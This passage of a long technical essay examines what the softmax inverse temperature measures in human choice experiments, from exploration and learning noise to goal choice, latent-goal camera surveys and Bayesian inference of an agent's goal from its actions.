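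Part of β here therefore reflects what the observer does not know, though perhaps a small part. If the 14% is a share of the noise variance, β would be about 8% higher in a model that included the missing influences.

Both kinds of variability also grew in the longer games, in proportion to each other. If people were adding randomness to explore, only the random kind might be expected to grow. Wang and Wilson suggest that a common mechanism controls how much both kinds affect choices. Giving less weight to the observed payouts would produce the same pattern, because every other influence on the choice would then count for more by the same factor.

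### Response times and time pressure

Feng and colleagues used response times to narrow down the causes of a lower β. In their drift-diffusion model, the brain accumulates noisy evidence about which machine is better, and the person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold in either direction. Suppose that the evidence grows on average at a rate kΔu, where Δu is the difference in value, that its noise has variance c² per unit of time, and that the thresholds are at b and −b. If the process starts midway between the thresholds, the choice follows a softmax with

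β = 2kb/c².

A weaker signal, a lower threshold and more noise can therefore all reduce β by the same amount. They can be partly distinguished by response times, but not by choices alone. The table uses baseline values of Δu = 1, k = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 1, and its response times exclude the time taken to see the options and press a button.

| | β | Probability of choosing the better option | Average decision time, relative to the first row |
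|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Signal k halved | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1.06 |
| Threshold b halved | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.26 |

Someone with a weaker signal takes slightly longer, while someone with a lower threshold decides in about a quarter of the time. But multiplying the signal, the threshold and the standard deviation of the noise by the same number changes neither choices nor response times. Researchers therefore usually set the standard deviation to 1 and interpret the rate of accumulation as a ratio of signal to noise.

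In the Horizon Task, participants responded faster overall when more choices remained, and their speed depended less on the difference in payouts. Feng and colleagues found that both the threshold and the signal-to-noise ratio changed between short and long games, but the change in the ratio had by far the larger effect, so haste probably doesn't explain most of the extra variability. The ratio could have changed because the signal became weaker or because the noise became stronger, and a weaker signal could simply mean that the difference in payouts mattered less to participants.

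*The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* used the same task to study why older adults show less random exploration, and attributed the difference to the threshold. The temperature can therefore differ between age groups because of the threshold, but between short and long games mainly for another reason.

The model also predicts that β should fall under time pressure, because people in a hurry should settle for less evidence even if they value the options as much as before. If the signal and the noise stay the same, halving the evidence threshold halves β. A researcher who compared hurried and unhurried groups using choices alone might conclude that the hurried group cared less about the options. Time pressure might also make people rely more on habit, which would change the baseline. The researcher would have to vary the difference in value to separate this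 effect from a lower threshold.

### Noise in learning

In the Horizon Task, a participant can work out each machine's value from the four payouts on the screen. In many other tasks, people have to remember an estimate of each option's value and update it after each reward. If the updating is imprecise, a person who always picks the option with the highest estimate will still sometimes pick the wrong one.

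Learning noise and choice noise produce different patterns of choices. Suppose one noisy update leaves the estimate for option A 10 points too low. The person may then prefer B for many choices in a row, until further rewards correct the estimate. A random slip at the moment of choice affects only that choice. With a long enough sequence of choices, a researcher can use this difference to estimate both kinds of noise.

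Experiments published in 2019 by the neuroscientist Valentin Wyart and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise in 59 people choosing between options whose rewards drifted over time. In one condition, participants saw only the reward from the option they chose, and in the other they also saw the reward they would have received from the option they rejected. Exploration serves no purpose when both rewards are visible, so if choice noise reflects exploration, it should disappear in the second condition.

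When participants saw only one outcome, the best model needed both learning noise and a softmax. When they saw both outcomes, a model with learning noise that always chose the highest estimate fitted far better than one with learning noise and a softmax. Across the experiments, learning noise accounted for most of the choices that went against the option with the higher estimated value. Brain activity after a reward and pupil dilation also predicted how variable participants' learning was from trial to trial, so the noise was not just a convenient term in the model.

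Fitting an ordinary softmax to the same choices would have included the learning noise in the temperature, because the observer would have calculated values from the rewards as a perfect learner would, while the participants acted on different values. In such a task, part of 1/β measures the gap between the values the observer calculates and those the agent uses.

### Changing rewards

In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023) asked how the two kinds of noise respond to different sorts of uncertainty. They recruited 200 people for an experiment and another 200 for a replication, and kept 154 and 142 after exclusions. Everyone chose between two options under three conditions. In the reference condition, each option had a fixed average reward. In the second, individual rewards varied more around a fixed average. In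 the third, the volatile condition, the averages changed.

Participants made more mistakes in both harder conditions, but the fitted parameters changed only in the volatile one, where people learned faster and had lower learning noise and a higher choice temperature. No parameter differed significantly between the reference condition and the one with more variable rewards (p = 0.995 for temperature). The extra mistakes with more variable rewards came from the difficulty of the task, so an error rate would have been a poor guide to temperature.

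The rise in temperature fits deliberate exploration, because when averages change, what a person knows about the neglected option goes out of date and trying it again becomes worthwhile. People with a higher choice temperature switched options much more often (correlation 0.71), whereas people with more learning noise switched slightly less often (correlation −0.14).

Lee and colleagues explain the drop in learning noise by arguing that precise learning uses up mental resources, and that people devote more of them to it when accurate updating matters more. This is the same trade-off as in the information-cost derivation of the softmax, but here it affects the learning noise rather than the temperature. The changes in learning noise and temperature were unrelated across individuals (a correlation of −0.03). A single β fitted to these data would have combined the fall in learning noise with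 the rise in temperature.

Something else could have raised the temperature in the volatile condition. Because learning rate and β trade off, an overestimated learning rate tends to come with an underestimated β, and the volatile condition showed this combination of a high learning rate and a low β. Lee and colleagues tested for this problem by simulating participants with shuffled parameters, and the fitting procedure did not create the correlations they had observed. However, the volatile condition also had longer rounds than the reference condition, and results from the Horizon Task suggest that longer rounds may encourage exploration even if averages do not change.

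*Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* found a similar change in temperature but a different change in learning. Adolescents and adults collected rewards in stable and volatile environments. Both groups chose more randomly in the volatile one, which helped them collect more rewards, and anxiety impaired this adjustment. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, both groups had lower learning rates there. A lower learning rate and a lower β both weaken a person's response to a recent reward, so the trade-off between the two parameters cannot explain this result. The studies' agreement on temperature makes it more credible that people choose more randomly when rewards are volatile.

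### Consistency and variety

In Swait and Marley's model, agents value spreading their choices across options. Encouraging variety should therefore lower β, and encouraging consistency should raise it, even if the values of the options don't change.

Wallin and colleagues tested this with a prime, a cue meant to influence later choices without dictating them. The prime made people more inclined either to be consistent or to seek variety. Wallin and colleagues interpret β, which choice modellers call the scale factor, as a property of the decision maker, whereas the standard interpretation attributes it to differences between people or other noise. They conclude that balancing exploitation against exploration reasonably explains why choices vary.

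A prime of this kind could change the baseline, by favouring whatever a person chose last time, without changing how sensitive people are to value. Suppose everyone in a group values A one unit more than B and has β = 1. If a consistency prime makes each person repeat their first choice, 73.1% will always pick A and 26.9% will always pick B. Fitting each person separately would suggest that everyone had become perfectly decisive and that more than a quarter preferred B, but fitting the pooled choices would still give β = 1.

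An agent can also prefer variety in the order of its choices. A softmax agent that picks A 73.1% of the time switches between consecutive choices 39% of the time. An agent that picks A equally often but never picks B twice in a row switches 54% of the time, because it places extra value on whatever it has not just had. An observer who looked only at frequencies would assign both agents the same β. Tests for a preference for variety therefore need the order of the choices as well as their frequencies.

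Economists have found more direct evidence that people sometimes vary their answers on purpose. In 2017 Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question three times in a row. Participants knew the question was the same and still gave different answers. They had no feedback to learn from and little time to forget their earlier answers, so exploration and forgetting are poor explanations. But a person who is nearly indifferent might answer differently each time without wanting a mixture. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* contrasts deliberate randomisation with this older account, in which choices vary more when preferences are weak. Offering people two options, one slightly better than the other in every respect, would help to distinguish the two accounts. Near-indifference implies that people would still sometimes choose the worse option, whereas someone who mixes to balance competing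 considerations would have no reason to.

### Higher stakes

Suppose option A pays $1 more than option B, and an agent picks A 73.1% of the time, so β is 1 per dollar. The experimenter then doubles all payments. If the noise stays the same, β stays at 1 per dollar and the agent picks A 88.1% of the time. If the noise grows in proportion to the payments, β falls to 0.5 per dollar and the agent still picks A 73.1% of the time. If higher stakes make the agent concentrate harder, β may rise. At 1.5 per dollar, for example, the agent would pick A 95.3% of the time.

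The experiments on learning suggest that some noise does grow with the payments. Lee and colleagues compared a model with constant learning noise to one with noise proportional to the size of each update, and the proportional model was clearly better in all three conditions. If that relationship holds when all rewards double, the updates and the noise will double too, and the part of β that reflects learning noise, measured per dollar, will halve. But Lee and colleagues observed this relationship among rewards of different sizes within one task, and participants might learn more carefully if the whole task paid more.

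The experiments on games that Haile and colleagues cite also give reason to doubt that β is constant, but diminishing returns to money can look like a change in β. If doubling a payment multiplies the difference in value by only 1.5, while β stays at 1 per unit of value, the agent picks A 81.8% of the time. An observer who assumed that value was proportional to money would conclude that β had fallen to 0.75 per dollar.

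### Which interpretations have support

Deliberate exploration has the strongest support, but only in tasks where people can learn something and use it later. In those tasks, people chose more variably when they had more choices left to make or when rewards were volatile, and most of the noise in their choices disappeared when they could see the outcomes of both options. Noise in valuation has strong support where people learn values from a series of rewards. The evidence for a wish for variety comes from repeated choices where people have little or nothing to learn. The information-cost interpretation has only indirect support, from the finding that people learn more precisely when precision is more useful.

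Choosing a career is not much like any of these tasks. People rarely make this choice, cannot see how the rejected career would have turned out, and may not know how much they would enjoy either. A temperature estimated from a few hundred plays of a slot machine might combine learning noise and exploration in different proportions than a temperature for career choices would, so there is little reason to expect it to predict how erratically the same person chooses between careers.

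## Experiments and surveys in which people choose or weigh goals

In a typical slot-machine experiment, the experimenter sets the goal of winning points, and participants choose only how to pursue it. A few recent experiments let people choose the goal as well. Some surveys are designed to infer people's goals from the products they choose. Both approaches require an account of where goal values come from and a rule for turning those values into choices.

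### Choosing which potion to learn

Molinaro and colleagues had 175 students play alchemists in an online game. On each of 144 trials, a player picked one of six potions to attempt and then added ingredients in order. Four potions were short, with two ingredients each, and the other two were long, with four. There were four ingredients and none could be repeated, so a short potion had 12 possible recipes and a long one had 24. The flask filled if the whole recipe was right and otherwise stayed empty. Players received course credit for taking part but nothing for making potions, and nobody told them to learn every recipe.

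Players succeeded on 51% of their attempts at short potions and 33% of their attempts at long ones. Even so, they chose each long potion on 19% of trials and each short one on 15%, so they were not just picking whatever was easiest. Molinaro and colleagues considered three main sources of goal value:

- **Performance** is a running estimate of how often the player succeeds at a potion.
- **Learning progress** is the recent change in performance. The model calculates it from how much the player's results depart from the performance estimate, and how this changes between attempts.
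- **Latent learning progress** is progress that the player can infer without any success. Someone who has ruled out half the combinations of a padlock is closer to opening it, although every attempt so far has failed. The model measures this as the share of possible recipes still untried, and sets it to zero once the player finds the right one. A high number therefore means that most of the search lies ahead.

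After each attempt, the model moves its estimates for the chosen potion towards the latest figures, at a speed set by a learning rate. The probability of choosing potion g is then

p(g) = exp(Σ β_f V_f(g)) / Σ exp(Σ β_f V_f(h)),

where V_f(g) is the potion's current score on factor f, β_f is the weight on that factor, and the outer sum in the denominator runs over all the potions h.

Some models also included a direct preference for or against potions with related recipes. For example, one long recipe consisted of two short ones joined together. The table gives each model's responsibility, roughly the share of players it accounts for.

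| Factors in the model | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Performance, latent learning progress | 0.63 |
| Performance, latent learning progress, related recipes | 0.22 |
| Performance, learning progress | 0.12 |
| Performance, related recipes | 0.04 |
| Performance only | 0.00 |

The best model remained the best when Molinaro and colleagues added a tendency to repeat earlier choices, or counted a recipe as learned only after three successes. The comparison shows that latent learning progress explains choices better than ordinary learning progress does. It doesn't show whether people also use ordinary progress, because none of the five models combined the two.

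Molinaro and colleagues summarise earlier studies that supported ordinary progress as an influence on choice. Ten and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose repeatedly among four learning activities of different difficulty and found that performance and learning progress both affected the choice. Poli and colleagues (2022) found that novelty and learning progress guided people who were exploring activities out of curiosity. The potion game does not contradict these results. Its feedback is all or nothing, so performance stays flat through a long run of failures and then jumps, and players see little ordinary progress before they succeed. People can see progress much earlier in activities where skill improves gradually.

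### What the negative weights mean

The best model's average weights were negative, at about −4.0 for performance and −2.8 for latent learning progress, as calculated from the group averages that Molinaro and colleagues report. Suppose a player with these weights can choose among three potions, and that the running estimates are accurate.

| Potion | Performance | Share of recipes untried | Weighted total | Probability of choice |
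|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet attempted | 0 | 1 | −2.8 | 0.19 |
| Half searched | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.76 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.06 |

The player prefers unsolved potions that are close to being solved, a pattern that neither weight would produce alone. The weight on the share of untried recipes favours mastered potions, for which that share is zero, and the weight on performance counteracts this.

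Simpler habits could produce much the same behaviour. One player reported working on a single recipe at a time and moving on after finding it, which doesn't require keeping track of how many recipes remain. None of the models compared included this rule. A general tendency to repeat choices doesn't capture it well, because this player repeats a choice only until it succeeds. Interrupting the search would help distinguish the two accounts. A player who tracks the remaining recipes should return to the potion with the smallest share untried, while one who just finishes the current recipe before starting another has no reason to favour that potion.

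The share of untried recipes is also correlated with the chance of success on the next attempt. If half the recipes remain, that chance is 1 in 6 for a short potion and 1 in 12 for a long one, yet latent learning progress is 0.5 for both. Players who care about succeeding soon should prefer the short potion, while players who care about the share of the search completed should be indifferent. An experiment could compare potions at points where latent learning progress is equal.

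Players chose the long potion made from two short recipes a little less often than the other long potion (18% of trials against 21%). Molinaro and colleagues reproduced this pattern with simulated players that had no distaste for related recipes. These players could reuse ingredient sequences that had worked before, so they solved the related potion sooner and then chose it less often. The difference disappeared when the simulated players could not reuse sequences. A gap in choice frequencies between two goals can therefore come from differences in how fast people learn to reach them.

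### Why the weights include the temperature

The formula has no separate inverse temperature. If a player's true value for a potion is Σ w_f V_f(g) and the player chooses by a softmax with inverse temperature β, then each fitted weight β_f equals βw_f. As in the basic model, β and w_f cannot be estimated separately from the choices.

The ratio of the weights does not depend on β. The average weights are −4.0 for the success rate and −2.8 for the share of recipes untried, so a rise of 0.1 in the success rate reduces a potion's attractiveness about as much as a rise of 0.14 in the share untried.

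Comparisons between people are less reliable. Molinaro and colleagues sorted the players into four groups by behaviour. One group of 39 players performed poorly and switched potions often.

| | Weight on performance | Weight on latent learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| This group | −2.93 | −1.74 |
| All other players | −4.25 | −3.06 |
| Ratio | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Molinaro and colleagues describe this group as less sensitive to both factors, but the weights also fit a group that cared about the same things as everyone else and chose more erratically. More erratic choice would shrink both weights by the same proportion, and given the reported standard errors, the difference between 0.69 and 0.57 is small enough to be chance.

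Paying participants a few cents for one of the potions would provide an outside unit of value, if money matters equally to everyone. But it might change why people play, which would defeat the purpose of using a game without rewards.

### Staying with a goal that has stalled

Potions take one trial to attempt, but many goals need sustained work before they yield any reward. In *Building agency*, a thesis defended at Caltech in May 2026, Aenugu (2027) had people collect sets of cat, hat and car tokens. Players earned 10 points for a set of seven and nothing for an incomplete set. On each round, they chose which token to try for. In one type of block, the most productive choice succeeded 80% of the time and the other two 20%. The most productive token changed every 30 rounds. Players kept their tokens when they switched, so they did not lose their progress on an unfinished set.

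Suppose a player has five cats and two hats when a new block begins, and hats become easy to collect. At an 80% success rate, the five missing hats would take 6.25 rounds on average. At 20%, the two missing cats would take 10 rounds, so hats are the better choice. If the player had six cats, the last one would take 5 rounds, and the player should finish the cats. The right choice also depends on how different the success rates are. If they were 60% for hats and 40% for cats, the player with five cats should keep collecting cats, because the cats would take 5 rounds and the hats 8.3.

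Aenugu compared players with a simulated agent that makes this kind of calculation and discounts delayed rewards. When the agent preferred one set but another had more tokens in it, players chose the fuller set more often than the agent's preferred set. They also switched away from the fuller set less often than from the agent's preferred set. A general reluctance to switch would not explain this difference, since it would apply to both sets. Players had to discover which token was easy to collect, and they improved within each block. But even in the second half of a block, they chose the most productive token less often than the agent did.

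Her explanation is that a goal gains momentum, which combines the progress already made with its speed. She reports that a model based on momentum predicted choices better than the alternatives she tested. Momentum also approximates the time left until a goal is complete and takes little computation, so it would often guide people well and mislead them mainly when conditions change.

Players in both experiments were drawn to nearly complete goals. In the potion game this was often sensible, because each failed recipe raised the chance that the next would succeed. In Aenugu's task, tokens already collected do not make the next token easier to get, so the task gives better evidence that progress attracts people beyond what it contributes to future reward. An observer who fitted a softmax using the agent's values would mistake this attraction for a low β.

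### Pursuing two goals before a deadline

Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, studied goals that can compete or be pursued together. Their 89 participants played 60 rounds of 15 trials, collecting A-points and B-points. Finishing a round with at least 10 points of one kind paid 5 cents, and finishing with at least 10 of each paid 10 cents. On each trial, participants accepted or declined an offer. Some offers added a point, and others swapped a point of one kind for one of the other. Responses to the swaps showed whether participants were building up both totals together or securing one goal first.

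The researchers calculated the best response to every offer by working backwards from the last trial. Early in a round, participants departed from it in 42% of their choices on average, but towards the end they played almost optimally. This could be read as showing that they chose almost at random early on and more precisely as the deadline approached.

Two other explanations need no change in β. A wrong choice early in a round usually does little harm, because there is time to recover, so a softmax agent with a constant β would also make more mistakes at the start. The departures may also be systematic. Ott and colleagues found that participants' choices early in a round depended heavily on a standing preference for one strategy over the other, and that planning became the stronger influence as the end approached. Someone who always pursues both goals at once will often choose differently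 from the optimal agent, but an observer who knows about this preference can predict their choices quite well.

### Inferring goals from choices of cameras

In experiments like these, the researcher knows which goal a person is pursuing, or can at least narrow it to a short list, but in product surveys the researcher sees only the product chosen. Li (2013), in *The Role of Antecedent Volition on Consumer Evaluative Processes and Choice Behavior*, tried to recover several hidden goals from choices of digital cameras.

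Suppose a camera's value to a person is a weighted sum of how well it serves two goals, taking good pictures and being easy to carry, and that resolution helps only with pictures. If pictures have a weight of 0.5 and each step in resolution adds 4 to picture quality, the step adds 2 to the camera's value. It also adds 2 if pictures have a weight of 0.25 and the step adds 8. From the person's choices, we can tell how much resolution matters to them, but not whether they care a lot about pictures or think resolution improves pictures a lot.

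Li's model has five parts:

1. Before seeing the cameras, a person has a prior weight W(k) for each goal k. It depends on characteristics such as experience with cameras.
2. Each camera i serves goal k to a degree A(i, k), which is a weighted sum of the camera's features. The same feature can count differently for different goals.
3. The attainability of goal k is the expected best result among the cameras on offer, I(k) = (1/μ) log Σ exp(μA(i, k)). Here μ is a scale that can differ between goals.
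4. Someone who adapts to the options shifts weight towards attainable goals, with new weights proportional to W(k) exp(I(k)). Someone who does not adapt keeps the prior weights. The model gives each person a probability of being the adapting type.
5. For each goal, a softmax gives the probability of choosing each camera if only that goal counted. The model averages these probabilities across goals, using the weights from part 4.

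Part 4 is a softmax over goals, with the prior weights as the baseline distribution and attainability as the goal value. The parameter β is 1 for people who adapt and 0 for people who do not.

The model's developers regard this adaptation, together with repeated choices by the same people, as the key to identifying the hidden goals. Suppose the two goals have equal prior weights, with attainabilities of 2 for pictures and 1 for carrying. A person who adapts gives pictures a weight of 0.73. If a better camera raises the attainability of pictures to 3, the weight rises to 0.88, although resolution still has the same effect on picture quality. Changes in the options therefore change the goal weights but not the effects of features on the goals.

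### What the camera model assumes

Averaging the probabilities in part 5 gives the same predictions as assuming that a person draws one goal at random and chooses by that goal alone, although Li presents the model as an account of people who pursue several goals at once. An adapting person draws a new goal for every choice, while a person who does not adapt keeps one goal throughout the survey. The non-adapting part of the model is therefore the same as Greene and Hensher's latent class model, with goals in place of classes.

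This matters most for compromises. Suppose two goals have equal, fixed weights, and three cameras serve them as follows.

| Camera | Pictures | Carrying | Probability if the person adds the goals together | Probability if the person picks one goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in pictures | 4 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Specialist in carrying | 0 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

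When choosing a camera, someone who balances two goals will usually buy a compromise between them, while someone who picks one goal at a time will usually buy a camera specialised for that goal. A survey that included many compromises could therefore test whether people weigh goals together.

The measure of attainability also has a weakness. Because it is based on the softmax, it rises when the same option appears twice. Li's main survey showed people two, four or eight cameras at a time. Going from two cameras to eight of similar quality raises the attainability of a goal by (log 4)/μ. Li fixed μ at 1 for three of the goals, which gives an increase of about 1.4 for each, and estimated it at about 0.10 and 0.08 for the other two, which gives increases of about 13 and 17. Only the weights of those two goals changed noticeably from one choice to the next. Li takes this to mean that the two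 goals are more sensitive to the options available, but under the model's formula, much of the change could be a response to the number of cameras shown.

### Testing the camera model

Li first asked 105 camera owners what they had wanted when they bought their cameras, and made a list of goals from their answers. In the main survey, 1,890 people each made eight choices among hypothetical cameras and ticked the goals they would pursue, 5.3 on average. Li fitted the model to the choices without using the ticked goals, and it fitted best with five hidden goals. A latent class model fitted best with four classes, but its Bayesian information criterion was 165 points worse.

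A third survey made the comparison more demanding. Another 1,002 people each made 16 choices among real cameras, with a wider range of prices. Without refitting, the goal model's score was 2,240 points better than the latent class model's, though the advantage was modest for any single choice. If we ignore the penalty for parameters, the scores imply that the goal model typically gave the chosen camera a probability of about 28%, compared with about 26% for the latent class model and about 20% for guessing among the four to six cameras on offer.

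The hidden goals were also partly related to the stated ones. For example, one matched the goal of taking good pictures, and another matched a combination of four goals, including being easy to use and easy to carry. But two hidden goals matched keeping up with new technology, and Li reports only the matches that were positive and statistically significant. We would also expect some matching because the model calculates prior weights from people's experience and circumstances. Keen photographers may tick certain goals and also prefer certain cameras, even if the model hasn't found the goals that connect the two.

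About 75% of people had less than a 30% chance of being the adapting type, so the evidence that separates goals from ordinary classes of preference comes mainly from a minority. Owning a more advanced camera and taking trips for photography were associated with more adaptation, but self-rated expertise was not.

The two models gave different estimates of what people would pay for new features. The latent class model's estimate for increasing resolution from 12 to 14 megapixels was 70% higher than the goal model's. For improvements in zoom, the gap was 26% within the range covered by the survey and 425% outside it. Nobody observed what people actually paid, so we cannot tell from these figures which model is right.

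### Could a model without goals do as well?

In 2016 Akshay Vij and Joan Walker argued in *Transportation Research Part B* that a simpler model can often match a choice model with hidden variables. The two-goal sum above is easy to simplify. If we multiply the goal weights by the effects of each feature, we get an ordinary softmax over features that makes exactly the same predictions without goals. The adapting part of Li's model is harder to simplify, but a latent class model whose class sizes changed with the options on offer could make the same predictions, also without goals.

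Dellaert, Swait and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals’ Decisions in the Presence of Multiple Goals*, accept that choices alone rarely reveal how people decide, and that the benefits of goal-based models are not yet firmly established. They propose that researchers start with data for which goal-based models and their rivals would make different predictions. The rivals should include flexible models, because beating a basic softmax would convince few people. All the models should then predict choices and stated goals that were not used to fit them. Finally, researchers should examine the individual choices on which the models disagree to check that the goal-based model does better for the reasons its theory gives.

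Testing a model on new choices helps detect whether it has merely fitted the noise in the choices it was fitted to. This test cannot show that the hidden variables are goals, because an equivalent model without goals would predict the new choices equally well. People's stated goals can provide evidence that they are, provided that people know their goals and report them honestly.

The camera study meets much of this standard. It predicted choices in a new sample and did not use the stated goals to fit the model. However, its only rival model was a latent class model with fixed class sizes, which leaves many alternatives untested. One is a model in which the effect of price levels off, which might have closed part of the gap because the third survey used a wider range of prices. Testing such a model would need no new data.

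### Goals as thresholds

So far, every goal has contributed to a score that other goals can also raise or lower. Dellaert and colleagues point out that a goal can act as a constraint instead. Someone choosing a dessert might want the tastiest one that is healthy enough. They would reject any dessert below that health threshold, however good it tastes, and extra healthiness above the threshold would not affect their choice.

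Choices can reveal whether an agent weighs health against taste or requires a minimum level of health. Suppose each agent is offered a fruit salad, which scores 5 for taste and 8 for health, or a chocolate mousse, whose scores we vary. One agent adds taste to half of health and chooses by a softmax with β = 1. The others rule out any dessert below their health threshold and choose among the rest by a softmax on taste. The table gives each agent's probability of choosing the mousse.

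| Taste of mousse | Health of mousse | Adds the scores | Threshold of 5 | Threshold varies among 3, 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.635 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

With a fixed threshold, the probability of choosing the mousse jumps when it becomes healthy enough. If the threshold varies between people or occasions, the average probability rises in smaller steps, and with enough different thresholds it would look as smooth as a softmax. Varying only the health score could therefore miss the threshold, so improving the taste is a better test. The agent that adds scores will accept a poor health score if the mousse is delicious enough, so its probability of choosing the mousse approaches 1 as the taste improves. For the agent with a varying threshold, the probability can't exceed one third while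 the health score is 4, because that score meets the threshold only a third of the time.

Such a ceiling would rule out a simple weighted sum, but it would not show that the goals lack a common scale. A softmax that subtracts 50 from the value of any unhealthy dessert makes practically the same choices as a strict threshold. An experiment can show that no temptation it offered was enough, but someone might still give in to a larger one.

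A threshold can also produce smooth preferences when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a participant in Ott and colleagues' task has a 1/4 chance of gaining an A-point on each remaining trial, ignoring the exchanges. With six trials left, the chance of reaching 10 points is 17% from 7 points, 47% from 8 and 82% from 9. Each point raises the expected payment, so the participant should value every one. After the last trial, 8 and 9 points are worth the same because both fall short of 10. To detect a threshold, an observer should therefore concentrate on choices near the deadline, when little uncertainty remains.

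Other rules for combining goals produce their own patterns of choice. Dellaert and colleagues describe several rules that analysts use to recommend decisions, and people might follow similar ones.

| How the person treats the goals | What choices should show |
|---|---|
| Aims for an ideal level of each | Improvements help up to the ideal, and going past it makes an option less attractive |
| Puts one goal strictly first | Other goals matter only between options that tie on the first |
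| Judges an option by the goal it serves worst | Improvements elsewhere make no difference |

All of these rules can give each option a score when the list of options is finite. For example, if one goal comes strictly first, a large enough weight on it reproduces the ranking. But under these rules, the rate at which one goal can make up for another may vary between options or fall to zero.

A more radical objection is that some goals cannot be compared at all. Suppose someone would choose a career in law over one in music half the time, and would choose a slightly better-paid legal career over the original one 95% of the time. If law and music had the same value, the softmax would imply that the person also chooses better-paid law over music 95% of the time. Many people would probably still be torn between the two, and some philosophers take this as a sign that neither career is better and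 that they are not equally good either.

Correlated noise, as with the two versions of the piano goal, is a less radical explanation because it keeps the values of all three careers on the same scale. The two legal careers differ only in salary, so their noise is correlated. Suppose the raise is worth 0.2, and the difference in noise has a standard deviation of 0.12 between the two legal careers and 1.4 between law and music. With normal noise, the person picks the better-paid legal career over the original 95% of the time, but over music only 56% of the time.

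Offering a range of salaries would help to separate the explanations. If the careers can be compared on a common scale, each raise makes law a little more likely, and a raise worth 1 takes it to 76%. If they cannot be compared, the probability of choosing law might stay at 50% over a range of raises and begin to climb only once the salary is large enough to decide the choice.

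## Inferring a goal from observed actions

An observer with a short list of possible goals can often tell which one an agent is pursuing from a few of its actions. The usual method uses the softmax rule to calculate how probable each observed action would be under each goal, then applies Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal given those actions.

### Updating on each step

Let P(g) be the observer's prior for goal g. Once the agent has taken actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, the probability that it is pursuing g is

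P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × π(a₁|s₁, g) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ, g),

where π(a|s, g) is the softmax probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in state s.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor with goal A at one end and goal B at the other. A step towards the goal it wants is worth 1 more than a step towards the other. With β = 1, the agent steps towards A with probability 0.731 if it wants A and 0.269 if it wants B. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(β), or about 2.7, so each step towards A multiplies the odds that the agent wants A by exp(β), and each step towards B divides them by the same factor. The table gives the odds for an observer who starts out undecided.

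| Steps observed | Odds for A if β = 1 | Odds for A if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 towards A | 2.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3 towards A | 20 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 towards A, 1 towards B | 7.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 towards A | 22,000 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

An observer who began with odds of 9 to 1 against A would favour A by only 2.2 to 1 after three steps at β = 1. At β = 0.2, the same observer would still think B about five times as likely as A.

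If the observer knows how the agent chooses its goals, the right prior is those choice probabilities, which are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for the three-goal agent of earlier sections. The calculation then gives the agent's likely goal on this occasion, but not how much the agent values it. For example, an agent that walks straight to C may choose A on most other days. To estimate goal values, the observer has to infer the goal on many occasions and use how often each goal is chosen.

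### What a short list rules out

Earlier sections showed that behaviour in one environment does not determine an arbitrary reward and leaves one free number for every state. Considering only a short list of candidate goals removes most of that freedom by assumption. For example, an observer who considers only goals A and B has already ruled out the possibility that the agent simply enjoys walking.

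The observer needs only a few more steps to infer a goal from a longer list. With 1,000 equally likely goals instead of two, it takes about ten steps at β = 1 to reach odds of 20 to 1, if each step counts equally against all the other goals. The observer can only distinguish between goals that predict different actions. If A and B are both at the same end of the corridor, the agent's steps towards them are not evidence for one over the other.

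The method can also go badly wrong if the true goal is not on the list, because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, even if the agent is pursuing none of them. Suppose the agent is walking to a door near A. After six steps, the observer will favour A over B by 403 to 1, although the agent wants neither. Or suppose the agent is a guard who repeatedly walks six steps one way and six steps back. The odds return to even after each round. An observer who considered only A and B and fitted β to the steps would get zero, which means random choice, although the guard is perfectly predictable.

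### Goals that change

An agent may also change its goal. Suppose it takes six steps towards A and then turns back. An observer who assumes a fixed goal and β = 1 will not favour B until the agent has taken seven steps back, whereas one who allows a 10% chance of a switch after every step will favour B after two. But the second observer is less confident while the agent is still heading for A, with odds of only 15 to 1 on A after the first six steps.

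Allowing goals to change at any moment creates a different problem. In *Latent goal models for dynamic strategic interaction*, Iqbal, Yin and colleagues studied monkeys playing a video game against each other. One monkey used a joystick to steer a puck towards a line, and the other moved a bar to block it. In the model, a player's goal is the place on the screen where it wants to be at that instant, and the player moves the joystick to get closer to it.

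Almost any movement fits some sequence of such goals, as Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge. They deal with this partly by favouring goals that change smoothly and partly by restricting, early in fitting, how players respond to the gap. They also penalise goals far outside the screen, because when a monkey pushes the joystick as far as it will go, every goal beyond a certain distance fits equally well. The inferred goals may still be useful for prediction, but they depend on these assumptions as well as on the monkeys' movements.

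### How people infer goals

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer each other's goals in roughly this way. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Participants were told that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. Each of the 99 animations paused before the dot arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

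In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys to a single marked goal, then judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place.

Baker and colleagues compared the answers with the predictions of four models. All four use a softmax for the alien's steps, with a larger penalty for longer steps, but differ in their assumptions about its goal. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings.

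| Model | Assumption about the goal | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
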